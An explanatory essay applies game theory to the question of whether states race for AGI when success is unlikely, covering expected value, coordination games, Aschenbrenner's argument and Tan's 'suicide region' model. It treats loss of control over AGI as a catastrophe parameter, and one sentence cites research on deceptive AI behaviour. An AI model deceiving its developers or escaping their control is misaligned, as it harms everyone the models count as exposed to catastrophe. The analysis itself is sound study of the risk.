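# Do Winner-Take-All Stakes Make States Race for Artificial General Intelligence When Success Is Unlikely?

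## The question and the game theory it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Technology companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and some strategists believe that the first state to get it would dominate all the others. They conclude that a rational state will race for AGI even though it will probably fail, because a large enough prize is worth pursuing even with a small chance of winning it.

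In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that a state that rushes an AGI into use may have only a low chance of keeping it under control, but the state that comes second has no chance of controlling it. Tan concludes that governments will prefer the low chance to none. Judging this argument takes some game theory, because each state's best move depends on what its rivals do. It also requires specifying which outcome the low chance refers to.

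### Three kinds of odds

Feasibility odds are the chance that anyone builds AGI within the period considered. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of AGI arriving by 2040 faces low feasibility odds.

A state's winning odds are its chance of being the first to build AGI, given that somebody builds it. A mid-sized country might feel certain that AGI is coming and still have low winning odds, because other countries own nearly all the chips.

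Control odds are the chance that the finished AGI does what its makers intend and causes no catastrophe. If a state's laboratories lead the world by a year but its engineers cannot tell whether the system will obey them, the state has good winning odds and poor control odds.

These odds affect a government's incentives differently. Low feasibility odds reduce the expected prize, but they also reduce the threat, since the rival will probably fail too. Low winning odds don't reduce the threat. Low control odds make the prize worth less to whoever wins it, and the damage may reach everyone else. Tan's slim chance refers to control odds, so the argument does not automatically apply to a state that doubts AGI will work at all.

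Formal models differ in which of these they allow to vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate variables. In its model, two states compete for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. One variable measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system, and another measures how far the frontrunner leads. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses adds none. The 15 percent is a judgement call based on expert surveys. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on that scale.

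In the basic model of *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will build AGI, which sets the probability that AGI is feasible at 100 percent. Their basic result therefore applies to governments that expect AGI, and it offers little guidance to one that thinks AGI may not be feasible.

### Expected value

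Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and gives a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million. Its expected value, the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, is $1, so the ticket is a bad buy. If the jackpot rises to $5 million, the expected value rises to $5 and the ticket becomes a good buy, even though the buyer will still almost certainly win nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out a standard view that a rational self-interested player should prefer a higher expected payoff to a lower one. The case for racing when success is unlikely relies on the same reasoning, that a large enough prize can outweigh poor odds.

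But someone who skips the lottery keeps the $2 and is no worse off when a stranger wins, whereas a state that skips the race might have to live under the winner's power. The ways of losing the race also differ much more than losing lottery tickets do.

Take some invented numbers. Feasibility odds are 50 percent, this state's winning odds are 40 percent, and control odds are 80 percent whoever wins. The state's chance of getting the prize is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16 percent. The remaining 84 percent breaks up as follows:

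| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI, and the state has wasted its money | 50% |
| The rival builds AGI first and controls it | 24% |
| One side builds AGI and loses control of it | 10% |

To decide whether to race, a state should value each outcome separately, weight the values by probability, add them up, and compare the total with the total for staying out. Staying out changes the odds as well as the spending, since the rival may then win by default or may slow down. A large enough value on any one outcome outweighs the rest. Two analysts who agree on every probability can therefore disagree completely about racing if one considers defeat the worst outcome and the other considers extinction the worst.

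### Dominant strategies and stable outcomes

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. A strategy is dominant if it is a player's best reply whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Roussel and colleagues illustrate the second idea with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both care more about having company. Whichever shop one friend goes to, the other does best to go there too, so there are two equilibria and neither friend has a dominant strategy. This rules out the friends settling on different shops, since either would do better by joining the other, but it does not determine which shop they will choose.

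An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both confess than if they both keep quiet. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND, the American research organisation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison story to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

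Arms races seem to fit the same pattern. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple nuclear version but denies that AI works this way. Building the weapon lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that builds it alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build it, each loses 1 and neither can take anything. Each cell below lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

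| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. Racing is therefore dominant for A and, by the same reasoning, for B, so both race and get −1 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. The order of the payoffs, whatever their exact sizes, makes this a prisoner's dilemma: racing alone is best, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing, and holding back alone is worst.

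Trust would not stop A from racing, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. A promise between them to hold back would need something outside the game to enforce it.

In a coordination game, trust is most of the problem. The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, and either can leave to catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives payoffs for the hunters that serve equally well for two states:

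| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A does best by matching B. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing. If B races, A does better by racing too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and believe it describes the contest over superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma.

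Both states may prefer restraint and still end up racing. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to race or hold back. Holding back is then worth 2 to A on average, and racing is worth 3. With these payoffs, A must be more than 75 percent confident that B will hold back before doing the same is the better choice. A frightened state may therefore race in a coordination game, and from outside its behaviour would look the same as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, though, reassurance could persuade it to hold back.

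The two games differ in whether a state would rather race alone against a rival that is holding back or have both hold back. If it would rather race alone, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of losing control is bad enough to make racing unattractive even when the rival holds back, it is in a coordination game. Much of the argument about AGI depends on this comparison, though it is not always put that way.

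### What the winner gets

A contest is winner-take-all if the first to succeed gets nearly all the value and the rest get almost none. First-mover advantage, a more general idea, is the value of being first to AGI minus the value of being second. It can be large or small, and it could be negative if latecomers can copy cheaply. Roussel and colleagues put the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where being first brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes all. Tan assumes an advantage of 1. On Tan's account, the first firm in an ordinary patent race gains some market share, whereas the first state to AGI would end the second state's independence.

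A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, is the strongest of the three ideas. A country might earn trillions from AGI without having this advantage if its rivals could still defend themselves.

The idea grew out of work by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage quoted in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper), he reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the lead that might result a "decisive strategic advantage". According to the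 summary in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), he asked whether a single AI project could pull far enough ahead to achieve "complete world domination". Strategists who worry about an AGI race have mostly asked this question about states rather than projects, which might be quite small.

### The security dilemma, and who is playing

When one state arms for its own protection, its neighbours cannot be sure what the forces are for, so they arm as well, and all of them may end up less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on Robert Jervis's 1978 work, note that it is especially likely when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI seems a hard case, since the same data centre could serve hospitals one month and weapons designers the next. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the version that is a prisoner's dilemma,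 in which each state has an incentive to arm whatever the others do, all would benefit from mutual restraint, and no higher authority could enforce an agreement.

This analysis treats the United States or China as one player with one set of payoffs, which is a considerable simplification. Private companies build most of the systems, and they have their own investors, customers and competitors. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, saying this was necessary to win the AGI race. Google's nearest rivals in that race include other American firms.

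*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes simulation games about AI development in which some races ran strictly between companies, some between companies with state backing, and some directly between states. Companies raced each other especially when governments ignored the risks and let them develop AI as they liked. A government could therefore preside over a race it never chose to enter. It could also decide on restraint but have no quick way to impose it. Rapid progress in a country's laboratories is thus weak evidence about what its government wants.

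Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices, while acknowledging that states, firms and researchers are running several overlapping races. Roussel and colleagues justify modelling only two states by noting that few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. That is a fair reason to leave out most countries, but a weaker reason to treat each of the remaining two as a single decision-maker.

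### Five positions on the race

Writers who accept roughly this framework still disagree about what states will do, or should do. Some hold that the stakes justify entering the race even when success is unlikely. Tan argues that the prospect of a shared catastrophe will not stop a race once it has begun. Abraham and colleagues argue that states are bound to race only while the advantage of being first outweighs the risk of hurrying. Katzke and Futerman contend that racing defeats its own purpose, because the assumptions that make it attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Others look to threats or bargains to hold states back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) explores the hostile approach with a model in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other.

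## The case for entering the race at long odds

Some strategists think a state should race for AGI because losing to a rival would be far worse than wasting the money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the fullest case for this view in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He did not think the odds were long himself. He considered AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. But most of his argument concerns what the winner would gain, so people who think AGI is much less likely can also use it.

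### Aschenbrenner's national-security argument

A country that falls behind in one military technology can usually make up for it with strengths elsewhere. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence is different because it would speed up progress in every technology at once. Billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientists, could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

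Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems improve very quickly. He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the country that falls behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

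The Gulf War shows what a lead of decades can do against a state without nuclear weapons, as Iraq was. It is not evidence that AI would produce such a lead in a year or two.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models level with those of second-tier American laboratories, but he argued that the United States couldn't relax because he expected China to catch up if it tried. In his view, China could make good enough chips, had added about as much electricity generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and could steal algorithms or finished models from badly guarded American companies. He thought a dictatorship with superintelligence might last forever, because a robot army and police force that always obeyed would end the threat of coups and revolts.

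He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", at least early on, because a party that cheated for a few months could gain a decisive lead. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. He also claims that a comfortable lead would give the United States time for safety work, but other writers dispute this.

This argument combines several claims that a reader could accept or reject separately. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, identifies four: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States can gain it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is still its best option once rivals have reacted. A government that thinks success is unlikely doubts the third claim. Aschenbrenner's military examples mostly support the first.

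### The same view in Washington

American officials have said similar things, usually without mentioning odds. In July 2025 the introduction to the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* described "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", The Hill reported. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website. That September he went further, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

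Taken literally, Bessent's remark puts no limit on how bad losing would be. He evidently doesn't apply it literally, since he also said in November that the two countries must work together to reduce AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) made the clearest official statement about control, telling commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment, and it concerns getting existing AI into military use, including deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. It is therefore at most indirect evidence of how the department would treat AGI.

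The term "super intelligence" can also mislead, because an official who wants to win at it may just want better chatbots and drones. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). But Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, treats the phrase as Trump's new label for artificial intelligence generally.

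### When racing is worth the cost

If nobody manages to build AGI, racing changes only the state's budget. It has spent extra money and has got back whatever useful technology came out along the way. If somebody does build AGI, racing changes two more things. It raises the state's chance of being first, which is worth that gain multiplied by the first-mover advantage. It may also raise the chance of catastrophe, since both sides hurry. These last two effects matter only if AGI is feasible, so the feasibility odds multiply them both. The state should race if:

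**feasibility odds × [gain in winning odds × first-mover advantage − added catastrophe risk × cost of catastrophe] > extra cost of racing − returns earned along the way**

This example uses invented numbers. AGI has a 5 percent chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, racing raises the state's chance of winning by 25 percentage points and the risk of a catastrophe by 5 points. Being first is worth $50 trillion more than being second, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The expected gain from racing is 0.05 × [0.25 × $50 trillion − 0.05 × $100 trillion], or $375 billion.

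| Cost of catastrophe | Expected gain from racing | Net cost of racing | Does the state race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.5 | No |
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.3, after returns of 0.2 | Yes |
| 300 | −0.125 | 0.3 | No |

So a state can sensibly race for AGI even if it thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that AGI is feasible. In the second row, it would race at any chance above 4 percent. The threshold is this low because the race brings returns along the way, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

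In the third row, the catastrophe outweighs the prize, so the bracket is negative. Higher feasibility odds then make racing worse, so no feasibility odds can justify paying for it. The bracket turns negative once a catastrophe costs more than 250 trillion dollars, only about two years of world output. Human extinction would presumably cost much more.

Low feasibility odds shrink the expected prize and the expected catastrophe by the same proportion but leave the cost of racing unchanged. They can therefore make the race too expensive, but they can't change whether it would be worth running for free. A state in the third row might still race if AI paid for itself. With a net profit of 0.1, it should race only if it puts the odds of AGI *below* 4 percent, so a government that thinks AGI is very unlikely may still invest heavily in AI.

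A low chance of winning weakens the case for racing much more than a low chance that AGI is feasible, because it shrinks the expected prize but may not reduce the expected loss from a catastrophe. Suppose racing gives a small country a 2 percent chance of being first. If AGI is feasible, the country's expected prize is at most 0.02 × 50, or 1. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, the country should stay out unless its entry raises the risk of one by less than one percentage point.

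Each of Aschenbrenner's claims affects a different term. Military dominance raises the first-mover advantage, and China's ability to catch up increases how much racing improves the United States' odds of winning. If a lead gives more time for safety, racing might even reduce the risk of catastrophe. The bracket would then be positive however bad a catastrophe would be, and only the expense would count against racing.

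The condition assumes that a catastrophe doesn't also destroy the winner's advantage, which makes racing look better than it is. It also assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive whether or not this state races. That is reasonable for Belgium but doubtful for the United States, whose companies do so much of the work. If AGI is possible by 2040 only because the United States races, the government has to count all the good and harm AGI would bring, including the chance that China builds it first.

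### Contests in which the losers also pay

The entry condition takes the rival's behaviour as given, but a rival that spends heavily reduces what anyone else can gain by entering. Economists study this with all-pay contests, in which every competitor pays but only one gets the prize. Research races are a natural example, since a losing laboratory can't get its money back.

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2019) modelled the AGI race as a contest between two teams for a prize worth 1. A team's chance of success is *a* × *x* / (*b* + *x* + *y*), where *x* is its own investment and *y* is its rival's. The best chance its technology allows is *a*, and *b* measures how hard the research is. Each team maximises its chance of winning, provided it expects at least to break even.

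If each unit of investment costs *c*, a team can break even only if total investment by both sides is at most *a*/*c* − *b*, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient invests up to that amount, and the other stays out.

For example, suppose *c* is 1, *b* is 0.2, and the ceilings are 0.6 for Team A and 0.5 for Team B, which makes their coefficients 0.4 and 0.3. Team A invests 0.4, which is more than the total investment at which Team B could break even, so Team B would lose money by investing any amount. If the research gets harder and *b* rises to 0.7, both coefficients turn negative and neither team enters.

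The result suggests that a winner-take-all prize does not make everybody race. A bigger prize raises the coefficients, and a big enough one will bring somebody in, but only the strongest team enters unless teams are tied. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that AGI's difficulty would keep the number of serious teams small, perhaps half a dozen worldwide.

If the leader wants profit more than victory, it invests less, which can give a weaker team reason to compete. With the original numbers, a profit-seeking Team A invests about 0.08. Team B, the weaker team, invests more, about 0.22, because it is still trying to maximise its chance of winning.

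An intermediate prize, for AI that is valuable but not dominant, also encourages investment. Suppose the harder version, in which nobody entered, had a second prize worth 0.4, and Team A's technology gave it at best a 40 percent chance of winning only that prize. This would add 0.16 to Team A's ceiling and raise its coefficient from −0.1 to 0.06, so it would enter. Naudé and Dimitri accept that such prizes make AGI itself more likely, but still want governments to offer them through public purchasing, so that safety conditions could be attached to the money. They would also tax unsafe AGI heavily.

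The second prize has the same effect in the entry condition as the returns along the way, and it now exists. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Most of this goes to companies, so a government can count only part of it as its own return. States also get military returns, even from models that fall short of AGI. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that even six days' lead with a model that finds security holes would give America time to fix its own before China could exploit them, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks' website.

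The model has a serious gap when applied to states. It gives a team that stays out a payoff of zero even if its rival wins, but Aschenbrenner's main argument is that a state could lose its independence if a rival wins. Adding this possible loss to the model would make the prize larger and draw in weaker states. States can also run at a loss for decades, which the model's break-even rule does not allow for.

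### The option to wait

A state that passes the entry condition might still do better by racing later. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain the general reasoning in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When an investor can postpone an investment that is hard to reverse and uncertain in value, waiting is valuable because the investor may learn that the project is hopeless and keep the money. Investing at once therefore makes sense only if the expected return exceeds the cost by some margin.

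The state that races in the table has feasibility odds of 5 percent and a net cost of 0.3, so racing now is worth 0.375 − 0.3, or 0.075. Suppose that in two years the state will know for certain whether AGI is feasible, but that racing then would add only 15 points to its winning odds instead of 25. If AGI turns out to be feasible, racing then is worth 0.15 × 50 − 5 − 0.3, or 2.2. The chance of this is 5 percent, so waiting is worth 0.11. The state should therefore wait, even though racing now would be better than never racing.

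Waiting is the better choice only if at least about 14 points remain to be gained after the delay. The case for racing *immediately* therefore depends on Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could be decisive, and even a very large prize isn't enough without it.

Competition does not always destroy the option to wait, even when whoever waits could lose everything. Helen Weeds showed this in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), which models two firms that can start research on a patent only one of them will get. The patent's value fluctuates, and luck determines when research succeeds. Under some conditions, one firm preempts the other, starting early for fear that its rival will start first. Under others, both hold back because each knows that its own start would set off a race, and they can wait even longer than they would if they cooperated.

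Two states that are unsure about AGI could behave like the firms in Weeds's model, each keeping its programme small to avoid provoking the other. But those firms can see each other start. A government that suspects its rival has a secret programme has much less reason to hold back.

### Where the odds stand in late 2026

Feasibility odds of 5 percent now look too low for any period of a decade or more. Roussel and colleagues draw on a late 2023 survey in which more than 2,700 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasts from that period predicted. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. Experts also underestimated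 it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some forecasts were far too low. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. But he also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. AGI in the sense used here would have to replace human thinking across most of the economy. The evidence supports much higher odds that AGI is feasible, but it doesn't show when AGI might be built.

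The United States' lead over China in AI is smaller than the official speeches might suggest. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). It ranked behind Claude Opus 5.5 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. One month's scores for released models are a rough guide to who would build AGI first. Still, a close contest strengthens the incentive to race, because extra effort is more likely to change the winner when competitors are nearly level.

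The odds of control are the hardest to estimate, and the researchers in the 2023 survey were divided on them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his forecasts have held up, concludes that research on deceptive AI behaviour has weakened his optimism about safety. However, the entry condition depends on the risk that racing adds, not the total risk. If racing adds 15 percentage points of risk, as Roussel and colleagues assume, instead of 5, the bracket in the example falls from 7.5 to −2.5, even with a catastrophe cost of only 100.

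This disagreement matters much more when AGI is more likely to be feasible. At 50 percent odds, racing in the example has an expected gain of $3.75 trillion if it adds 5 points of risk, and an expected loss of $1.25 trillion if it adds 15. A net cost of $0.3 or $0.5 trillion is small next to either figure.

### Can a big enough prize justify anything?

Multiplying tiny odds by a vast prize can produce absurd advice. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing it over look worthwhile. A strategist who says that nothing else would matter if China won seems to be making a similar argument.

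But the same reasoning applies to catastrophe. Suppose coming second would be as bad as catastrophe, so both get the same enormous value. Whether the state should race then depends only on whether racing adds more to its odds of winning than to the risk of catastrophe. If racing raises the odds of winning by 25 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 5, the state should race. If the rival responds by speeding up and the gain falls to 3 points, the state should stay out, however large the prize. To justify racing even then, the strategist has to argue that losing to China would be considerably *worse* than catastrophe. Some people may believe that about permanent dictatorship, but it is harder to defend if the catastrophe is extinction.

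Racing also has to be a better use of the money than the alternatives. A large prize also makes it worth paying for a small chance of a treaty, or of better methods for controlling AI, and these don't add to the risk in the same way. Aschenbrenner replies that a treaty would fail, which is again a claim about the odds of success.

The objection is stronger when the odds are so small that nobody can estimate them. Feasibility odds of 5 percent and 0.5 percent feel similar, but going from the first to the second cuts the expected gain in the example from 0.375 to 0.0375, far below the cost. A government in 2010 could reasonably have refused to spend trillions on such a guess. That reason for refusing would be hard to defend in late 2026, when the larger uncertainty is how much danger racing adds.

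## The case that a shared catastrophe does not stop the race

In the entry condition, the catastrophe risk that a state adds by racing should count against racing. David Tan, an associate professor of finance at the American University of the Middle East, argues that this added risk is zero once a race is under way. He reasons that an AGI that escapes control would harm everyone, no matter who built it, so a state is no safer if it lets its rival go first. Tan first made the argument in *The Suicide Region* (2025) and revised it in May 2026. His argument contradicts the common intuition that states will hold back if the possible disaster is large enough.

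### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states are developing AGI and the game ends when one of them deploys it. That state is the leader and the other is the follower. The payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V*, the value of an AGI that stays under control
- *S*, the follower's share of that value, which is 0 if the winner takes all
- *I*, the leader's investment
- *D*, the cost of a catastrophe to each state
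- *p*, the control odds

The leader gets its share of the value if control holds, suffers the catastrophe if control fails, and pays for the investment either way:

**Leader's payoff = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I**

The follower gets the remaining share if control holds and suffers the same catastrophe if it fails:

**Follower's payoff = SpV − (1 − p)D**

A state is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal:

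(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I = SpV − (1 − p)D

The term (1 − p)D is on both sides, so it drops out:

(1 − S)pV − I = SpV

Moving the follower's share to the left gives (1 − 2S)pV = I, and so:

**Preemption threshold: V = I / [(1 − 2S)p]**

Once AGI is worth more than this threshold, a state would rather deploy it than come second. The formula does not include *D*, so a catastrophe a thousand times worse would not change the threshold. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He expects it to hold with more than two players, since all would suffer the same catastrophe.

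Deploying can be better than coming second and still be a bad idea. It is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires AGI to be worth more than a different amount:

**Survival threshold: V = [I + (1 − p)D] / [(1 − S)p]**

Unlike the preemption threshold, the survival threshold depends on *D*, the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the investment is 1, the probability of control is 0.5 and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 1 / 0.5, or 2. The survival threshold is (1 + 5) / 0.5, or 12, if *D* is 10, and it rises to 102 if *D* is 100.

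Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". An AGI worth 6 falls inside it in both cases:

| AGI worth 6 | Catastrophe costs 10 | Catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −3 | −48 |
| Follower's payoff | −5 | −50 |

Leading beats following by 2 in both columns. A state that expects its rival to deploy should therefore deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region is 10 wide when a catastrophe costs 10 and 100 wide when it costs 100. (Tan's paper prints this subtraction the wrong way round, but he is right that the region widens.)

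Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, builds on Tan's model to work out when the region exists. If the winner takes everything and control is less than certain, any catastrophe cost is enough for it to exist. If the follower would get a fifth of the value, the catastrophe cost in this example has to exceed about 0.67, which is still less than the investment. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find in a separate model that companies also race for AGI when the market is large enough, even though achieving it has negative expected value.

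Tan's model starts late in the race. Both states can already deploy an AGI, so feasibility odds don't come into it.

### States that think they are safer

The two states may not be equally careful, or may not believe they are. If a state thinks its own control odds are better than its rival's, deploying first has an extra attraction, because it replaces a more dangerous AGI with a less dangerous one. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". It equals the difference in control odds multiplied by *D*. When the winner takes all, it lowers the preemption threshold to:

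**V = [I − D × (own control odds − rival's control odds)] / own control odds**

Suppose a state puts its own chance of controlling an AGI at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10, the threshold falls from 2 to (1 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 1. If the loss is 100, the threshold is below zero, and the state would deploy even an AGI of no value to get ahead of its rival. A state may therefore hurry more the more it fears a catastrophe.

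Tan sees this reasoning among the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that his firm needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. Governments could easily think the same way about each other. If two rival governments do, both will hurry, though at most one can be right. Even that one may be less safe than it expected, because deploying sooner leaves less time for safety research.

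### Smaller disasters

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would do much to make governments cooperate, though many people hope it would frighten them into it. His examples of such a "warning shot" include a financial crash set off by a trading system and a power-grid program that cuts off hospitals. A warning shot might persuade both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, which would raise *D*. But *D* has no effect on the preemption threshold, and a higher *D* speeds up the race if each state thinks itself the safer one. Tan also cites work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner in which a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

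But a disaster would probably also change governments' estimates of the odds of controlling an AGI, which affect the threshold. If both states cut their estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 4, because an AGI that probably can't be controlled is less worth seizing. If instead the rival's system failed and only the rival's odds fall to 0.25, then with a catastrophe cost of 10 the saviour premium pushes the threshold below zero. Under Tan's formulas, a disaster could therefore slow the race or speed it up.

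Tan allows one exception, a disaster bad enough to make governments change the payoffs by imposing liability for unsafe deployment or sharing the prize. Kapelko objects that these remedies need an authority able to coerce the players, and no such authority exists above states. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states adopted binding treaties within months without such an authority, but the treaties covered early warning and emergency help and left countries free to keep building reactors.

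### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear war would also be a catastrophe for both sides, and fear of it seems to have restrained them. Tan attributes the difference to what happens to a state that waits. In a nuclear standoff, a state that can retaliate deters its rival from striking, so it survives by waiting and its payoff is about 0. It should strike first only if the expected payoff from striking is higher. If *p* is now the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal and *V* is the gain from doing so, *V* must exceed [I + (1 − p)D] / p, which is 12 or 102 with the same numbers as before. A state therefore needs a larger gain to justify striking when the war would be more destructive.

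The follower in an AGI race has no such protection, because it can't retaliate against a winner that dominates it or escape the catastrophe if the winner loses control. In a shorter version of the argument for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan calls mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the AGI race and says it no longer deters anybody.

The nuclear threshold has the same formula as the survival threshold when the winner takes all. The results differ only because Tan assumes that the nuclear state's rival waits, while the AGI state's rival deploys. His reason is that fear of retaliation holds back a nuclear rival. But an AGI rival inside the suicide region also expects to lose by deploying, even if nobody retaliates.

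*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same act. The post replies that nothing happens if neither side builds it. A state that considers losing control nine times as bad as winning would be good should prefer mutual restraint to building AGI alone once the chance of losing control exceeds 10 percent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect that comparison, because a state that builds alone can't lose it.

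### If both states can wait

Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. Adding that case, with a payoff of 0, changes the result. The table below again uses an AGI worth 6 and a catastrophe loss of 10. If both states race, each is equally likely to deploy first, so each expects −4, the average of −3 and −5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −5, −3 |
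| **A races** | −3, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a coordination game. The same is true throughout the suicide region, where leading is always better than following and always worse than nothing. Above the region the game changes:

| Type of game | Value of AGI if catastrophe costs 10 | Value of AGI if catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state wants to deploy | Below 2 | Below 2 |
| Coordination game | 2 to 12 | 2 to 102 |
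| Prisoner's dilemma | 12 to 22 | 102 to 202 |
| Both prefer racing to mutual restraint | Above 22 | Above 202 |

The last boundary is where Tan's "social planner" would approve deployment. The planner adds up both states' payoffs and so counts the catastrophe twice.

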